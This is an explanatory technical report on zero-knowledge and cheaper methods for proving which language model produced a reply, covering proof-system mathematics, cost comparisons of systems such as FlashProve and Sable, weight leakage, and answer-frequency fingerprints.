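In the sumcheck example, the checker needed two numbers, 12 and 16. Suppose the column (5, 6, 7, 8) holds the secret weights. The checker cannot compute the 16 herself because it depends on those weights, and the protocol would be useless if the provider could send any number in its place.

A *polynomial commitment* solves this. It fixes a polynomial in advance, and the provider can later prove the polynomial's value at any point the checker chooses. If the March record contains this kind of commitment, the provider can prove in June that the enrolled weights give 16 at (3, 5). The checker multiplies 16 by the value for the layer's input, gets 192, and accepts.

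One family of such commitments uses hash functions. The provider finds the value by *folding* the list of weights, replacing each pair of neighbours (a, b) with (1 − r)a + rb, where r is a challenge:

- with r = 5, the list (5, 6, 7, 8) becomes (10, 12)
- with r = 3, the list (10, 12) becomes 16

The checker has to make sure that the provider folded the enrolled list, which she can't see. To make this possible, the provider has stored the list in a redundant form called a *Reed–Solomon code*. It takes the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial,

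f(t) = 5 + 6t + 7t² + 8t³

and records the values of f at eight points, twice as many as there are weights. Two different lists of four weights give polynomials that agree at no more than three of the eight points, so their encodings differ in at least five places. The Merkle root that the provider publishes covers the encoded list. After the first fold it commits in the same way to the encoding of (10, 12), which is 10 + 12t² at the matching points.

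The checker then asks to see a few random places. Suppose she asks about t = 2. The provider opens f(2) = 109 and f(−2) = −43 in the original encoding. Half their sum is 33, and their difference divided by 2t is 38. Folding these with r = 5 gives −4·33 + 5·38 = 58, which must match the value in the shorter encoding, 10 + 12·4 = 58. If the provider had folded a different list, many places would fail this test, and enough random checks would almost certainly find one. In Solberg's proofs, the provider opens each column of encoded weights at 153 random places.

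The other main family uses elliptic curves. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that its commitment is a weighted sum of up to millions of points on a curve. Systems built on hashing avoid elliptic curves and may withstand quantum computers.

### Softmax, normalisation and activations

Between the matrix products, a language model applies functions that are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. *Softmax* turns scores into proportions using exponentials, *normalisation* divides a list of numbers by its typical size, and an *activation function* such as GELU makes a nonlinear change to each number separately. The usual solution is a *lookup argument*, in which the provider proves that every input-output pair it used appears in an agreed public table.

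Take a table for the function 10·e^(−x), rounded to whole numbers. It contains the pairs (0, 10), (1, 4), (2, 1) and (3, 0). The checker picks a random number β and turns each pair (u, v) into the single number u + βv. With β = 100, the table becomes 1000, 401, 102 and 3. Suppose the model has used the pair (1, 4) twice and (2, 1) once. The provider declares these counts and proves that

1/(Z − 401) + 1/(Z − 401) + 1/(Z − 102) = 2/(Z − 401) + 1/(Z − 102)

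at a random Z. The left side has one fraction for each use, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by its count. If the provider had used the false pair (1, 5), the left side would contain 1/(Z − 501). No entry on the right could cancel it, so the two sides would differ at almost every Z. The provider must commit to the pairs before β is chosen, and to the counts before Z is chosen.

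One such equation can cover only a limited number of lookups. In a field with p elements, p copies of the same false pair add up to p/(Z − 501), which is zero, so the cheating would go unnoticed. Solberg reports about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups for one long text, several hundred times his p, so his system divides them into groups of at most 2³⁰.

Division needs no table of quotients. The provider supplies the answer and shows that it is right. To prove that 17/5 rounds to 3, it shows that

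5·(2·3 − 1) ≤ 2·17 < 5·(2·3 + 1), that is, 25 ≤ 34 < 35

An answer of 4 would require 35 ≤ 34. A finite field has no notion of smaller or larger, so the provider proves an inequality by showing that the difference between the two sides appears in a table of small non-negative numbers. Square roots work the same way. Qu and colleagues report that earlier methods needed hundreds or even thousands of relations to prove such operations, while theirs needs one.

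Softmax combines these steps. The model finds the largest score, subtracts each score from it, looks up the exponentials in a table, adds them up and divides. Tables have limited precision, so the result only approximates the original function. In Wang's measurements, 16-bit tables for softmax, GELU and normalisation worsened perplexity by less than 10⁻⁴ in six combinations of model and dataset.

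### Linking the layers

A proof must cover both the arithmetic in each layer and the source of that layer's input. Otherwise, a provider could feed layer 40 with numbers from another prompt or another model and still prove that the layer processed them correctly. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* therefore sets three conditions for each matrix product: the input is the output of the preceding step, the multiplication is correct, and the weights match the commitment. To check the first condition, it combines all the entries of the input matrix, weighted by powers of a random number, does the same for the preceding output, and compares the results.

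Many systems based on sumcheck link the layers by working backwards from the reply. The proof starts with a value of the model's final scores at a random point. Sumcheck turns this into one value of the last weight matrix and one value of that layer's input. That input is the output of the previous step, so the provider proves its value next. The chain continues until it reaches the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, which the checker knows. This leaves at least one value to prove for each weight matrix, and the provider proves them all by opening the weight commitment.

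The provider also has to commit to the intermediate values, because the lookup arguments depend on them. Qu and colleagues commit to the weights once and reuse that commitment for every customer, but they make a new commitment to the intermediate values for each request. A checker can verify a subset of Wang's separate layer proofs, but she gets the full guarantee only if she verifies them all.

### Replacing the checker's challenges with hashes

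So far the checker has sent random challenges during the proof, which would require her to be online for every reply. The record would also be useless to anyone else, because a regulator who read it later could not tell whether the challenges were random or the two sides had agreed on them.

The *Fiat–Shamir transform* removes the conversation. The provider computes each challenge by hashing the statement and every message up to that point. In the sumcheck example, it would compute

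first challenge = H(statement, 70, s₁)

second challenge = H(statement, 70, s₁, first challenge, s₂)

and the checker would recompute both. The provider cannot fit s₁ to the challenge, because any change to s₁ also changes the challenge. The hash has to cover everything that the provider could vary. If it left out the claimed matrix product, for example, the provider could compute r = (1, 10) first and then claim the false row (9, 23).

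The provider can now make many attempts in private. It can alter a message slightly, hash again, and stop when it gets a favorable challenge. If one attempt succeeds with probability ε, then Q attempts succeed with probability at most about Qε. An error of one in two billion may be acceptable in a live conversation, but a single GPU can compute two billion hashes quickly. Solberg gives an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, which includes the effect of a puzzle that makes each attempt slower. After 2⁶⁴ attempts, the chance of success would be at most 2⁻³⁹, or about one in 550 billion.

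The proof is a file that anyone can check at any time, so anyone can also copy it. If a proof has to be recent, the statement it proves must include the checker's nonce. Solberg considers replay harmless when decoding involves no randomness, since the model would give the same reply again.

### Keeping the weights secret

Nothing described so far hides the weights. When the provider opened the value 16 at the point (3, 5), it gave the checker an equation for the four secret numbers:

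8w₁ − 10w₂ − 12w₃ + 15w₄ = 16

Four proofs with different challenges would normally give her enough equations to solve for all four weights. If she knows that the weights are 4-bit numbers, one equation may be enough. She can try all 65,536 possible lists of weights, and with challenges from a field of two billion elements, probably only one list will fit.

A short proof can't disclose much, but the disclosures add up if a provider proves every reply. Solberg's system is not zero-knowledge, and he calculates how many proofs it would take to reveal a secret model. Any half of a column's encoded values is enough to reconstruct the column. Each proof opens 153 random places out of about 4.2 million, so an observer would have half of them after roughly 19,000 proofs.

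Formally, a proof is zero-knowledge if someone without the weights could produce a fake record of it that is indistinguishable from a real one. That person may choose the challenges in advance, which a real prover cannot do. A real record therefore contains no information about the weights that wasn't already available.

To pass this test, the provider adds random numbers that cancel out in the checks. Sumcheck messages need a *masking polynomial*. Before the rounds begin, the provider picks one at random, say

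m(x₁, x₂) = 8 + 5x₁ + 11x₁² + 2x₂ + 7x₂²

It commits to m and announces its sum over the four positions, 82. The checker (or the hash) supplies a random multiplier, say 2, and the provider proves that m + 2g adds up to 82 + 2·70 = 222. Its message in round 1 is now

59 + 66X + 38X²

and the checker confirms that 59 + 163 = 222. Without the mask, she would have seen the coefficients 17, 28 and 8. The random coefficients of m hide them, so the message reveals nothing beyond the sum. The provider can't use a false sum for m to cover up a false sum for g, because it would have to know the multiplier in advance to make the two errors cancel.

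The opened value needs hiding too. The provider can add a random term to the weight polynomial that is zero wherever x₁ is 0 or 1, for example

5 + 2x₁ + x₂ + 9·x₁(1 − x₁)

At the four original positions this still gives 5, 6, 7 and 8, so the sum of 70 does not change. At (3, 5) it gives −38 instead of 16.

The commitment must also hide the weights. With hash-based commitments, the provider mixes random numbers into the weights before encoding them, so that a limited number of opened positions look random. It also salts the leaves of the Merkle tree. Each opening uses up some of this randomness, which is why FlashProve's commitment has a limited life.

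A system's name doesn't show whether it has these protections. Qu and colleagues call their system a zero-knowledge framework in their title, but in the paper they prove completeness and soundness and say that masking polynomials can add zero knowledge. Masks protect only the contents of a proof, and Anthropic warns, according to Infobae, that the time FlashProve takes to produce a proof could reveal something about the weights.

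### Why proving costs more than running

According to figures reported by Help Net Security, FlashProve needs about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. Solberg's system takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own inference. Matrix multiplication accounts for little of this time. When a model processes 4,096 tokens, it uses every weight in an ordinary layer 4,096 times, while the sumcheck prover needs only a few passes over the weight matrix. Solberg attributes almost all of his prover's work to commitments, lookups and the equations for steps such as rounding.

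Most of the prover's work comes from the intermediate values. Ordinary inference discards most of them within moments, but the prover has to commit to them. For a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters, Solberg counts about 6 × 10¹¹ committed numbers. At four bytes each, they would fill 2,400 GB, while the weights take up about 32 GB at one byte each. More than half of these numbers come from *attention*, the step that compares each token with all the tokens before it. With 40 attention heads in each of 64 layers, there are about 340 billion comparisons, and each one requires a committed number, a lookup and two equations. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples this part. Provers can save some of the work by rounding less often. Qu and colleagues removed nearly 30% of the rounding steps in attention by merging neighbouring ones.

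The hardware is also poorly suited to the task. AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but according to Xia and colleagues, field elements have 31 to 64 bits in newer proof systems and about 256 bits in those that use elliptic curves. A chip that works with 32-bit pieces needs 64 multiplications to multiply two 256-bit numbers in the standard way, before it reduces the result modulo p. Encoding and hashing also take time. Xia and colleagues cite a case in which committing to one polynomial with 2²⁸ coefficients and proving one of its values took 463 seconds on a server processor. When the data does not fit in the GPU's memory, the prover has to move it back and forth or recompute it. Solberg's system goes through the model twice so that it never has to hold more than one layer's intermediate values at a time.

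The length of the request determines which part of the proof takes the most work. Xia and colleagues measured proofs of fine-tuning steps with inputs from 64 to 2,048 tokens. The work of opening the weight commitment hardly changed, while the work on intermediate values grew with the input. If proofs of inference behave the same way, opening the weights would take almost as much work for a one-line question as for a long document, unless the provider proves several requests together.

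## Existing proof systems: cost, coverage and leakage

For years the usual test case for proofs of inference was GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Wang puts the proving time of ZKML, an early general-purpose system, at about an hour on an ordinary processor (CPU). In 2025 Qu and colleagues proved GPT-2 inference in under 25 seconds with zkGPT, which they report is about 185 times as fast as ZKML.

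zkLLM, a system from 2024, produced a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. According to Solberg, its largest run covered 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds, or about 2.6 tokens a second, on an A100, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA.

Researchers disagree about how much zkGPT and zkLLM proved. Xia and colleagues credit both with a complete forward pass, which is one run of the model over a text. Gailly and colleagues call zkGPT a partial implementation for a single token and say that zkLLM covers only some components, such as softmax. By either account, neither system proved the whole reply that a customer receives.

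### The fall in cost

DeepProve, by Gailly and colleagues, covers every token of the reply. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, Google's open model family. Checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raises the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute.

Wang's NanoZK makes a separate proof for each part of each layer, so many machines can work at once. Wang tested it on small pieces of models. A model's width is the number of values that represent each token, and GPT-2 has a width of 768. On a CPU, one attention step took 0.9 seconds to prove at width 16 and 184 seconds at width 256, and a full layer took 94 seconds at width 128. For GPT-2, Wang projects about 68 seconds a layer on a GPU, or 14 minutes for all twelve layers in sequence. The proofs are small, at about 83 KB for twelve layers. Wang intends the system for audits and decisions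 that can wait some minutes, not for live conversation.

In August 2026 a start-up called Attestable announced much higher rates for a much larger model, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* lists the company's figures and what is missing from them. On one H100, the NVIDIA data-centre GPU that followed the A100, Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for a single text of 16,000 tokens and 77 for four texts of 4,000. The company calls these alpha results. It has not named its proof system or published a soundness analysis, and nobody outside the company can rerun the benchmark.

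Solberg's system, Sable, allows a rough check of Attestable's figures because its code is public and it handles a model of almost the same size. In runs of similar shape, it proved 41 and 65 tokens a second on a different GPU, so Attestable's rates are plausible. Attestable's proof sizes are harder to assess because it reports 4 to 8 MiB, while Sable's proofs for those runs take up 346 and 239 MiB. Solberg hopes to shrink his proofs by adding a second proof that the first one passes verification, but he has built only parts of that step. Attestable may have a similar step working, but it has not explained how it gets its proofs so small.

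Anthropic's FlashProve followed in November and proves about 110 tokens per second. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, or 51 seconds per token, according to Infobae, citing Anthropic's technical report.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving rate | Proof size | Checking time | Weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 2.6 tokens/s | — | — | Yes |
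| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s per proof | — | — | Only with added masks |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2; Gemma 3 | — | 2.9; 1.4 tokens/s | — | 1 to 3.7 s | Yes, by design |
| NanoZK (2026) | One layer of width 128 | One CPU | 94 s per layer | 5.7 KB | 1.7 s for the attention part | Yes |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | — | 0.02 tokens/s | — | — | — |
| Attestable (2026), unaudited | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 | 53 to 77 tokens/s | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB | 0.16 to 0.65 s | Claimed |
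| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | One H100 | 110 tokens/s | 18.78 MB | 17 s | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 41 to 65 tokens/s | 135 to 346 MiB | 19 to 40 s | No |

The rates in this table count different things. The FlashProve and Sable rates include prompt tokens, which the model reads but does not generate. Sable's test texts had thousands of prompt tokens and 16 generated ones, so almost all the tokens counted in its rate of 44 a second are prompt tokens. The zkGPT row has no rate because, as Solberg notes, its paper does not state the number of tokens. NanoZK's row covers one layer of a very small model, and the VerInf figure comes from the developer of a competing system.

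Text length also affects the time needed. Sable took 57% longer for one text of 16,384 tokens than for four texts of 4,096, although the total was the same, because attention takes more work on longer texts. FlashProve works with at most 1,024 tokens, where attention is a small part of the computation.

Solberg makes the systems somewhat more comparable by dividing the proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters each token uses. This gives 30.2 trillionths of a second for zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve and 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable's 32-billion-parameter model. Proving time per unit of work fell by a factor of about 50 in two years. Part of the drop comes from better hardware, since Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100 and runs them faster. The measure still depends on the model. For a Qwen3 model that uses only about a tenth of its 30 billion parameters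 for each token, Sable's figure rises to between 3.4 and 6.3, partly because its prover still has to handle all the weights.

*AViD Workshop 2026* describes the same trend. It summarises a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen, whose group at the University of Illinois works on such proofs. Nobody has yet shown a real-time proof for a frontier model, but the paper concludes that such proofs are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

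### FlashProve's cost and limits

Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, which means that its layers contain many small networks (the experts) and send each token to only a few of them. A token therefore uses only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters. This lets the prover run on one GPU with 80 GB of memory, if the machine also has about 290 GB of ordinary memory to load the weights from in layer-sized pieces.

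At 110 tokens a second, a request with 1,024 tokens takes

1,024 / 110 ≈ 9.3 seconds

of GPU time. Solberg's account gives the same result, since a batch of 24 such requests took 223 seconds. The customer may wait much longer than 9.3 seconds, because the prover works on the whole batch at once and needs almost four minutes for it. She then downloads about 19 MB, several thousand times the size of the text, and checks the proof in 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Help Net Security reports 21 seconds on a single thread, so an ordinary laptop would probably manage.

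The 39-minute preparation adds little to the cost because it covers roughly 16 million requests, which works out to about a seventh of a millisecond each. Nearly all the cost comes from the 9.3 seconds of proving, or about two thirds of a cent per request at 2.50 dollars per GPU-hour, the price Solberg quotes for his own GPU. A service that proved a million requests of this length every day would need about 108 GPUs running continuously for the proofs alone.

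The overhead of 72 to 94 times comes from a comparison with vLLM, a popular serving program, running the same model on eight H100s. The overhead is 72 times across all runs and 94 times under the heaviest load. vLLM needed 0.10 to 0.13 seconds of GPU time for the same 1,024 tokens. Ticong specifies that this baseline is prompt processing, in which the model reads existing text. Generating text takes more GPU time per token because the model has to run again for each new token, so the overhead would be lower if measured against the total GPU time for producing a reply.

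The ratio of proving time to serving time depends as much on the serving program as on the proof system. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens takes 50 times as long as Solberg's own serving program and about 90 times as long as SGLang, which is faster. For the Qwen3 mixture of experts, the ratio to Solberg's program drops to 17, mainly because the program generates that model's text slowly. GPU-seconds per request are more useful to a provider budgeting for proofs.

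FlashProve also has limits that would rule it out for most current services. The prompt and reply together can contain only 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, and a commercial system prompt alone can be longer than that. The system also accepts only mixture-of-experts models. A 400-billion-parameter model that used all its parameters for every token would need about 25 times as much work per token, so even if FlashProve were extended to support it, the system would prove only four or five tokens a second on one GPU. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds proofs from reusable operators that can be combined for different architectures, which might make it easier to support other kinds of model.

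FlashProve leaves the architecture public, although a commercial developer may want to keep that secret too. This version also doesn't address the possible leak through proving times. That leak may be avoidable, at least for models that use all their parameters for every token. Sable took 92.3 seconds for Wikipedia text and 92.5 seconds for random tokens, because its prover does the same work whatever the values are. A provider could also release proofs at fixed times, although this would mean more waiting.

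The remaining doubt concerns the software. Anthropic's team stated the protocol and proved its soundness, completeness and zero knowledge in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It also wrote a Lean verifier that provably accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. That verifier is slow, so customers would normally use a fast one in C++, which has given the same results on every test proof but has no formal guarantee. In a dispute, a checker could run the Lean verifier instead. The team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system, and someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to check that they match.

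The prover has not been formally verified either, which matters more for secrecy than for soundness. A correct verifier rejects a false proof no matter what program produced it. But the provider's weights stay hidden only if the prover adds its random masks correctly, and a verifier would probably accept a proof with badly chosen masks.

### Which tokens a proof covers

To make a proof, FlashProve runs the model over a window of text and scores every possible next token at each position. A policy then determines which positions count and how the text must compare with the scores. The default policy treats the whole window as input and checks only the token that follows it, which must be the model's highest-scoring token. The proof therefore shows what the committed model would write next, but not who wrote the text in the window.

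Suppose the enrolled model replies "The maximum dose is 40 mg per day", and an intruder changes 40 to 400. The last token, "day", is still the model's top choice after "The maximum dose is 400 mg per", so a proof that covers only this token would pass.

Covering the whole reply doesn't have to take much more computation. The model has to process the full window either way, and Anthropic's researchers measured no difference in speed when they checked every token of the reply. However, the checker has to require a proof of the whole reply, because a proof for half of it gives her no assurance about the other half. FlashProve, which lacks Sable's stopping rule, also accepts a shortened reply as a complete one.

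When a proof covers every position, the mismatch between floating-point serving and the integer model becomes a problem even for an honest provider. Because of this mismatch, none of the 192 stored replies in Anthropic's test had the integer model's top token at every position. Ticong adds that the researchers only scored those replies and did not make full proofs.

The result is less surprising than it sounds. The top two tokens often have nearly equal scores, and a small rounding difference can then reverse their order. According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer model disagrees with the 16-bit original about the top token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If mismatches occurred independently at 6.8% of positions, a reply of n tokens would match throughout with probability

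0.932ⁿ

which is about 3% for 50 tokens and less than 0.1% for 100. Real mismatches are not independent, and a model may agree with its integer version more often on its own replies than on other texts. But a requirement of exact agreement at every position clearly doesn't suit a service that computes in floating point. It would reject an honest provider along with a dishonest one.

FlashProve therefore has an optional, looser policy that checks every token of a stored reply but allows tokens other than the model's top-ranked one, within limits that the user configures. Such a proof establishes that the text is likely enough under the committed model, but not that the model generated it.

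The limits determine how much a reply can differ from the model's own and still pass. Suppose they allowed any of the model's three highest-scoring tokens at each position. Then 3¹⁰⁰ different 100-token replies would pass. Many would be nonsense, but some might say something quite different from what the model would have said. A quantised copy of the same model usually ranks the same tokens near the top, so its replies would probably pass too. A fairly similar model might also pass on easy questions, where most models give the same answer. To interpret a "verified" result, the evaluator needs to know how often the claimed model's replies fail under the chosen limits and how often replies from the most likely substitutes pass.

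A provider can avoid the problem by serving the integer model itself, as Solberg's proofs assume. The proofs cover every generated token, the random sampling and the end of the reply, bit for bit. The provider then has to use the integer model for every reply it might later have to prove, and customers have to accept the model's speed and accuracy. Solberg's serving program took 1.86 seconds to read 4,096 tokens and generate 16 more, while SGLang did the same work in a little over one second. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

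A dishonest provider could also exploit gaps in Sable's exactness. On some inputs, an intermediate value exceeds its permitted range, so the integer model has no defined output and an honest prover cannot produce a proof. A customer can confirm such a failure by running the model herself, but only if its weights are open. The provider of a closed model might therefore claim a failure whenever it preferred not to prove a reply. In a similar trick, the provider refuses requests until the customer's nonce leads to a random seed it likes. To defend against this, Solberg suggests that the customer count the refusals for each prompt.

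Song tries to prove unmodified floating-point serving instead, including random sampling and the optimisations that commercial services use. In tests on five models, the method falsely rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic and none of 1.96 million rows of other operations. This is encouraging because exact integer proofs produce false rejections for such services. A proof still takes 450 seconds of GPU time, even for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. The paper is a single-author preprint, and nobody has yet reported an independent test.

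### What repeated proofs disclose

Sable is exact but does not hide the weights. Solberg's estimate that about 19,000 proofs would expose them all follows from how the provider stores them. Sable arranges the weights in columns of 2²³ (about 8.4 million) numbers and encodes each column redundantly as 2²⁴ numbers, any half of which are enough to reconstruct the column by linear algebra. The encoded numbers are in 2²² (about 4.2 million) groups of four.

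Each proof opens 153 randomly chosen groups in every column. After T proofs, the chance that a particular group is still unopened is about

e^(−153T / 2²²)

An observer has half of the groups when this equals 1/2, so

T = 2²² · ln 2 / 153 ≈ 19,000

About 13,700 proofs would be enough if no proof opened a group that an earlier one had already opened, and the overlaps account for the rest. After 1,000 proofs the observer has about 3.6% of the groups, and after 10,000 about 31%. Every proof opens groups in every column, so all the columns reach one half at about the same time and the whole model becomes readable almost all at once.

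For a commercial service, 19,000 proofs is very few, and a busy one could issue that many within hours. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per proof for a 4,096-token request, they would cost about 1,200 dollars to make, and the observer would have to store about 2.7 TB. Several customers could also pool their proofs. A provider would not be safe just by staying slightly below 19,000. Solberg shows that this many proofs are enough for linear algebra, but an observer who also uses the fact that the weights are small whole numbers might need fewer.

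None of this harms open-weight models, which Solberg built Sable for, but their proofs can still leak users' prompts. Sable can save time by proving several texts together, but checking the proof requires all the prompts and replies, and the proof reveals intermediate values from each of them. If a provider batched requests from different customers, each customer could learn what the others had asked. Solberg therefore limits a batch to one customer's texts, unless an auditor who is allowed to see the whole batch checks the proof.

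FlashProve's masks keep the weights from being gradually exposed, as long as the number of requests per commitment stays within the limit. Even with the masks, FlashProve needs a similar amount of computation per parameter and token to Sable, which suggests that hiding the weights need not take up most of the computation in a proof. The comparison is loose because the two systems use different hardware, text lengths and kinds of model.

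A developer should also ask whether a system's zero-knowledge property has been proved. Song describes his proofs as masked, and his verifier caught all 14 kinds of cheating he tried. But for the faster version of his design, he lists the *simulator* (the procedure for faking a record without the weights) as an open problem. The cheating tests support that version's soundness, but its secrecy remains unproved until someone supplies a simulator.

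*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) found that an accepted proof does not establish the model's effective size, which customers may care about. This is true even when the proof is both sound and zero-knowledge.

### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Some researchers have given up full proofs for speed. Anchuri and colleagues cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a few random paths through the network. The provider runs the model, commits to the output of every neuron with a Merkle tree, and sends the reply. The checker picks a random neuron in the last layer. She obtains its value, the values of the neurons that feed it and the weights connecting them, and recomputes the sum. Then she picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check until she reaches the prompt.

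For example, a neuron has inputs 2 and 3 with weights 4 and −1, so its value is 8 − 3 = 5. A provider that wants to claim 9 could pretend the first input was 3, because 12 − 3 = 9. But that input is the output of an earlier neuron, which the checker may examine next, so the provider would have to falsify that neuron's inputs too. The chain ends at the prompt, which the checker knows. The false 3 also feeds many other neurons in the next layer, whose claimed values would no longer match their sums.

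The path is essential. Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single neurons anywhere in the network, but found that two models usually differ noticeably only in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would probably pass even if the reply came from another model.

In experiments with ResNet-18, an image classifier, and Llama-2-7B, the path test always distinguished models that behaved very differently. It also detected every attempt by the researchers to forge the intermediate values, including by gradient descent, which adjusts the values step by step towards the desired false output. These results are weaker evidence than a soundness theorem, because a better forgery might succeed. The method also targets substitutes that behave quite differently, so a lightly quantised copy could well pass. The researchers recommend the test for services that answer many queries, which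 give a cheating provider many chances to be caught, and for providers that would face a penalty if caught.

Another protocol uses two servers, at least one of which must be honest. If their outputs differ, the checker asks both for an intermediate value from halfway through the computation. If those values agree, the dispute lies in the second half; otherwise, it lies in the first. Six such questions narrow 64 layers to one, and further questions narrow that layer to a single step, which the checker can verify herself. The protocol gives a definite answer with little computation, but a closed-model developer would have to let a second, independent party run its weights.

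*TOPLOC* handles floating-point differences with a *locality-sensitive hash*, which, unlike an ordinary hash, gives similar values for similar inputs. The provider hashes some of the model's intermediate values and sends the result with the reply. The checker runs the model on the same text and compares the two hashes, allowing for small deviations. In the paper's tests, the method detected every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms, even when the two sides used different types of GPU. The check is faster than the original inference because the checker can process the finished text in one pass. The checker needs the weights, so the method is limited to open models and to auditors with access.

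Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, verify inference with less overhead than zero-knowledge proofs by using techniques that protect private data during inference.

A checker can also save work within a full proof system by verifying only some of the layers. Wang ranks GPT-2's layers by how strongly the output reacts to changes in them. Checking the top half of the ranking covers 65% of the total sensitivity, compared with 54% for a random half. A provider that knows the ranking can cheat in the other half, so the checker has to keep her choice secret. Checking fewer layers saves the provider no work unless it commits to its intermediate values first and proves only the layers she then selects.

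The path test of Anchuri and colleagues is the fastest of these methods, but each check discloses all the weights that lead into the chosen neurons, which is a problem for a closed model. They outline ways to make the test zero-knowledge and expect this version to still be much faster than full proofs, but they have not yet built it.

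## Comparing fingerprints without showing them

If the provider re-quantised the model in May, its June commitment looks nothing like the one the evaluator signed in March. A fingerprint can still be evidence that the two models are related, because converting a model or tuning it lightly usually changes the measured features only a little. The evaluator compares the June measurement with the one from March, the *template*, and accepts if they are close enough.

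The owner may not want to publish the template, because anyone hoping to pass off a cheaper model as the owner's would learn from it which features to imitate. Some fingerprints also reveal secrets, such as which public model a secret one is based on, or numbers derived from the weights.

### A fingerprint made of one-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked four models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. He built a fingerprint from ten such questions, including a random city, a favourite colour and a coin flip, and asked each in four languages. This gives 40 combinations of question and language, or *cells*.

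To enrol a model, the checker puts each question to a deployment she trusts, many times over, and records how often each answer comes up. Later she does the same with the service and compares the two sets of frequencies using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD). For two distributions P and Q with average M, it is

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ · [H(P) + H(Q)]

where H is the entropy, −Σ p · log₂ p. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. She averages it over the cells and accepts the service if the average is no higher than a threshold.

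Here is an example with two questions:

| Question | March template | June service | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | heads 80%, tails 20% | heads 60%, tails 40% | 0.035 |
| Name a colour | blue 50%, green 50% | blue 50%, red 50% | 0.5 |

For the colour, M is 50% blue, 25% green and 25% red, so H(M) is 1.5 bits. P and Q each have an entropy of 1 bit, and 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The average over both questions is about 0.27, which is above her threshold of 0.25, so she rejects the service.

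She could be wrong, because the answers are random samples. A *false rejection* is an honest service that scores above the threshold, and a *false acceptance* is a substitute that scores below it. Suppose four honest services score 0.10, 0.14, 0.22 and 0.28, and four substitutes score 0.19, 0.26, 0.40 and 0.60:

| Threshold | Honest services rejected | Substitutes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
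| 0.25 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.30 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The *equal error rate*, here 25%, is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally frequent. It is useful for comparing methods, but a checker can pick another threshold. An auditor who publishes her rejections would probably choose a higher one.

Bruckner measured 165 models through OpenRouter, a large commercial router, using about 326,000 requests that cost $34 in total. He simulated an honest service by comparing two halves of the same model's answers (165 comparisons), and a substituted model by comparing halves from different models (27,060 comparisons).

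| Cells used | Queries, at 15 per cell | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

This is remarkably good for so few tokens, but an error rate of 7.3% is too high for the test to prove that any one service is cheating. An auditor who checked 1,000 services, 50 of which cheated, would catch about 46 of the cheats but also flag about 69 honest services.

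The errors are likely to be more frequent in practice, when the template comes from one host and the answers from another. A randomly chosen honest comparison scored lower than a randomly chosen dishonest one 97.1% of the time for the split halves, but 88.0% of the time when two hosts served the same model. A threshold that let through only 5% of substitutes would have rejected ten of the 34 pairs of hosts. Some of those hosts may have altered the model, but Bruckner also mentions harmless causes such as updated weights or openly declared quantisation.

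Bruckner's error rates come from comparisons between different models, so it is unclear how a model's 8-bit copy would score against the original. Heavy tuning can defeat the method. NVIDIA built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but its fingerprint is closer to those of Qwen models than to any Llama's. Bruckner also had to leave out services whose reasoning cannot be switched off, including OpenAI's o-series.

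A fingerprint can also suggest that a company's model is based on someone else's. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from a public Qwen model, almost the same as the median distance between two halves of the same model's answers (0.140). Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation, but a company might still not want its template in a public registry.

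A provider with the template could pass without a model by recognising the questions and drawing its answers from the recorded frequencies. Bruckner's defence is to reword the questions for each audit, but he has not yet tested whether the fingerprint still works after rewording.

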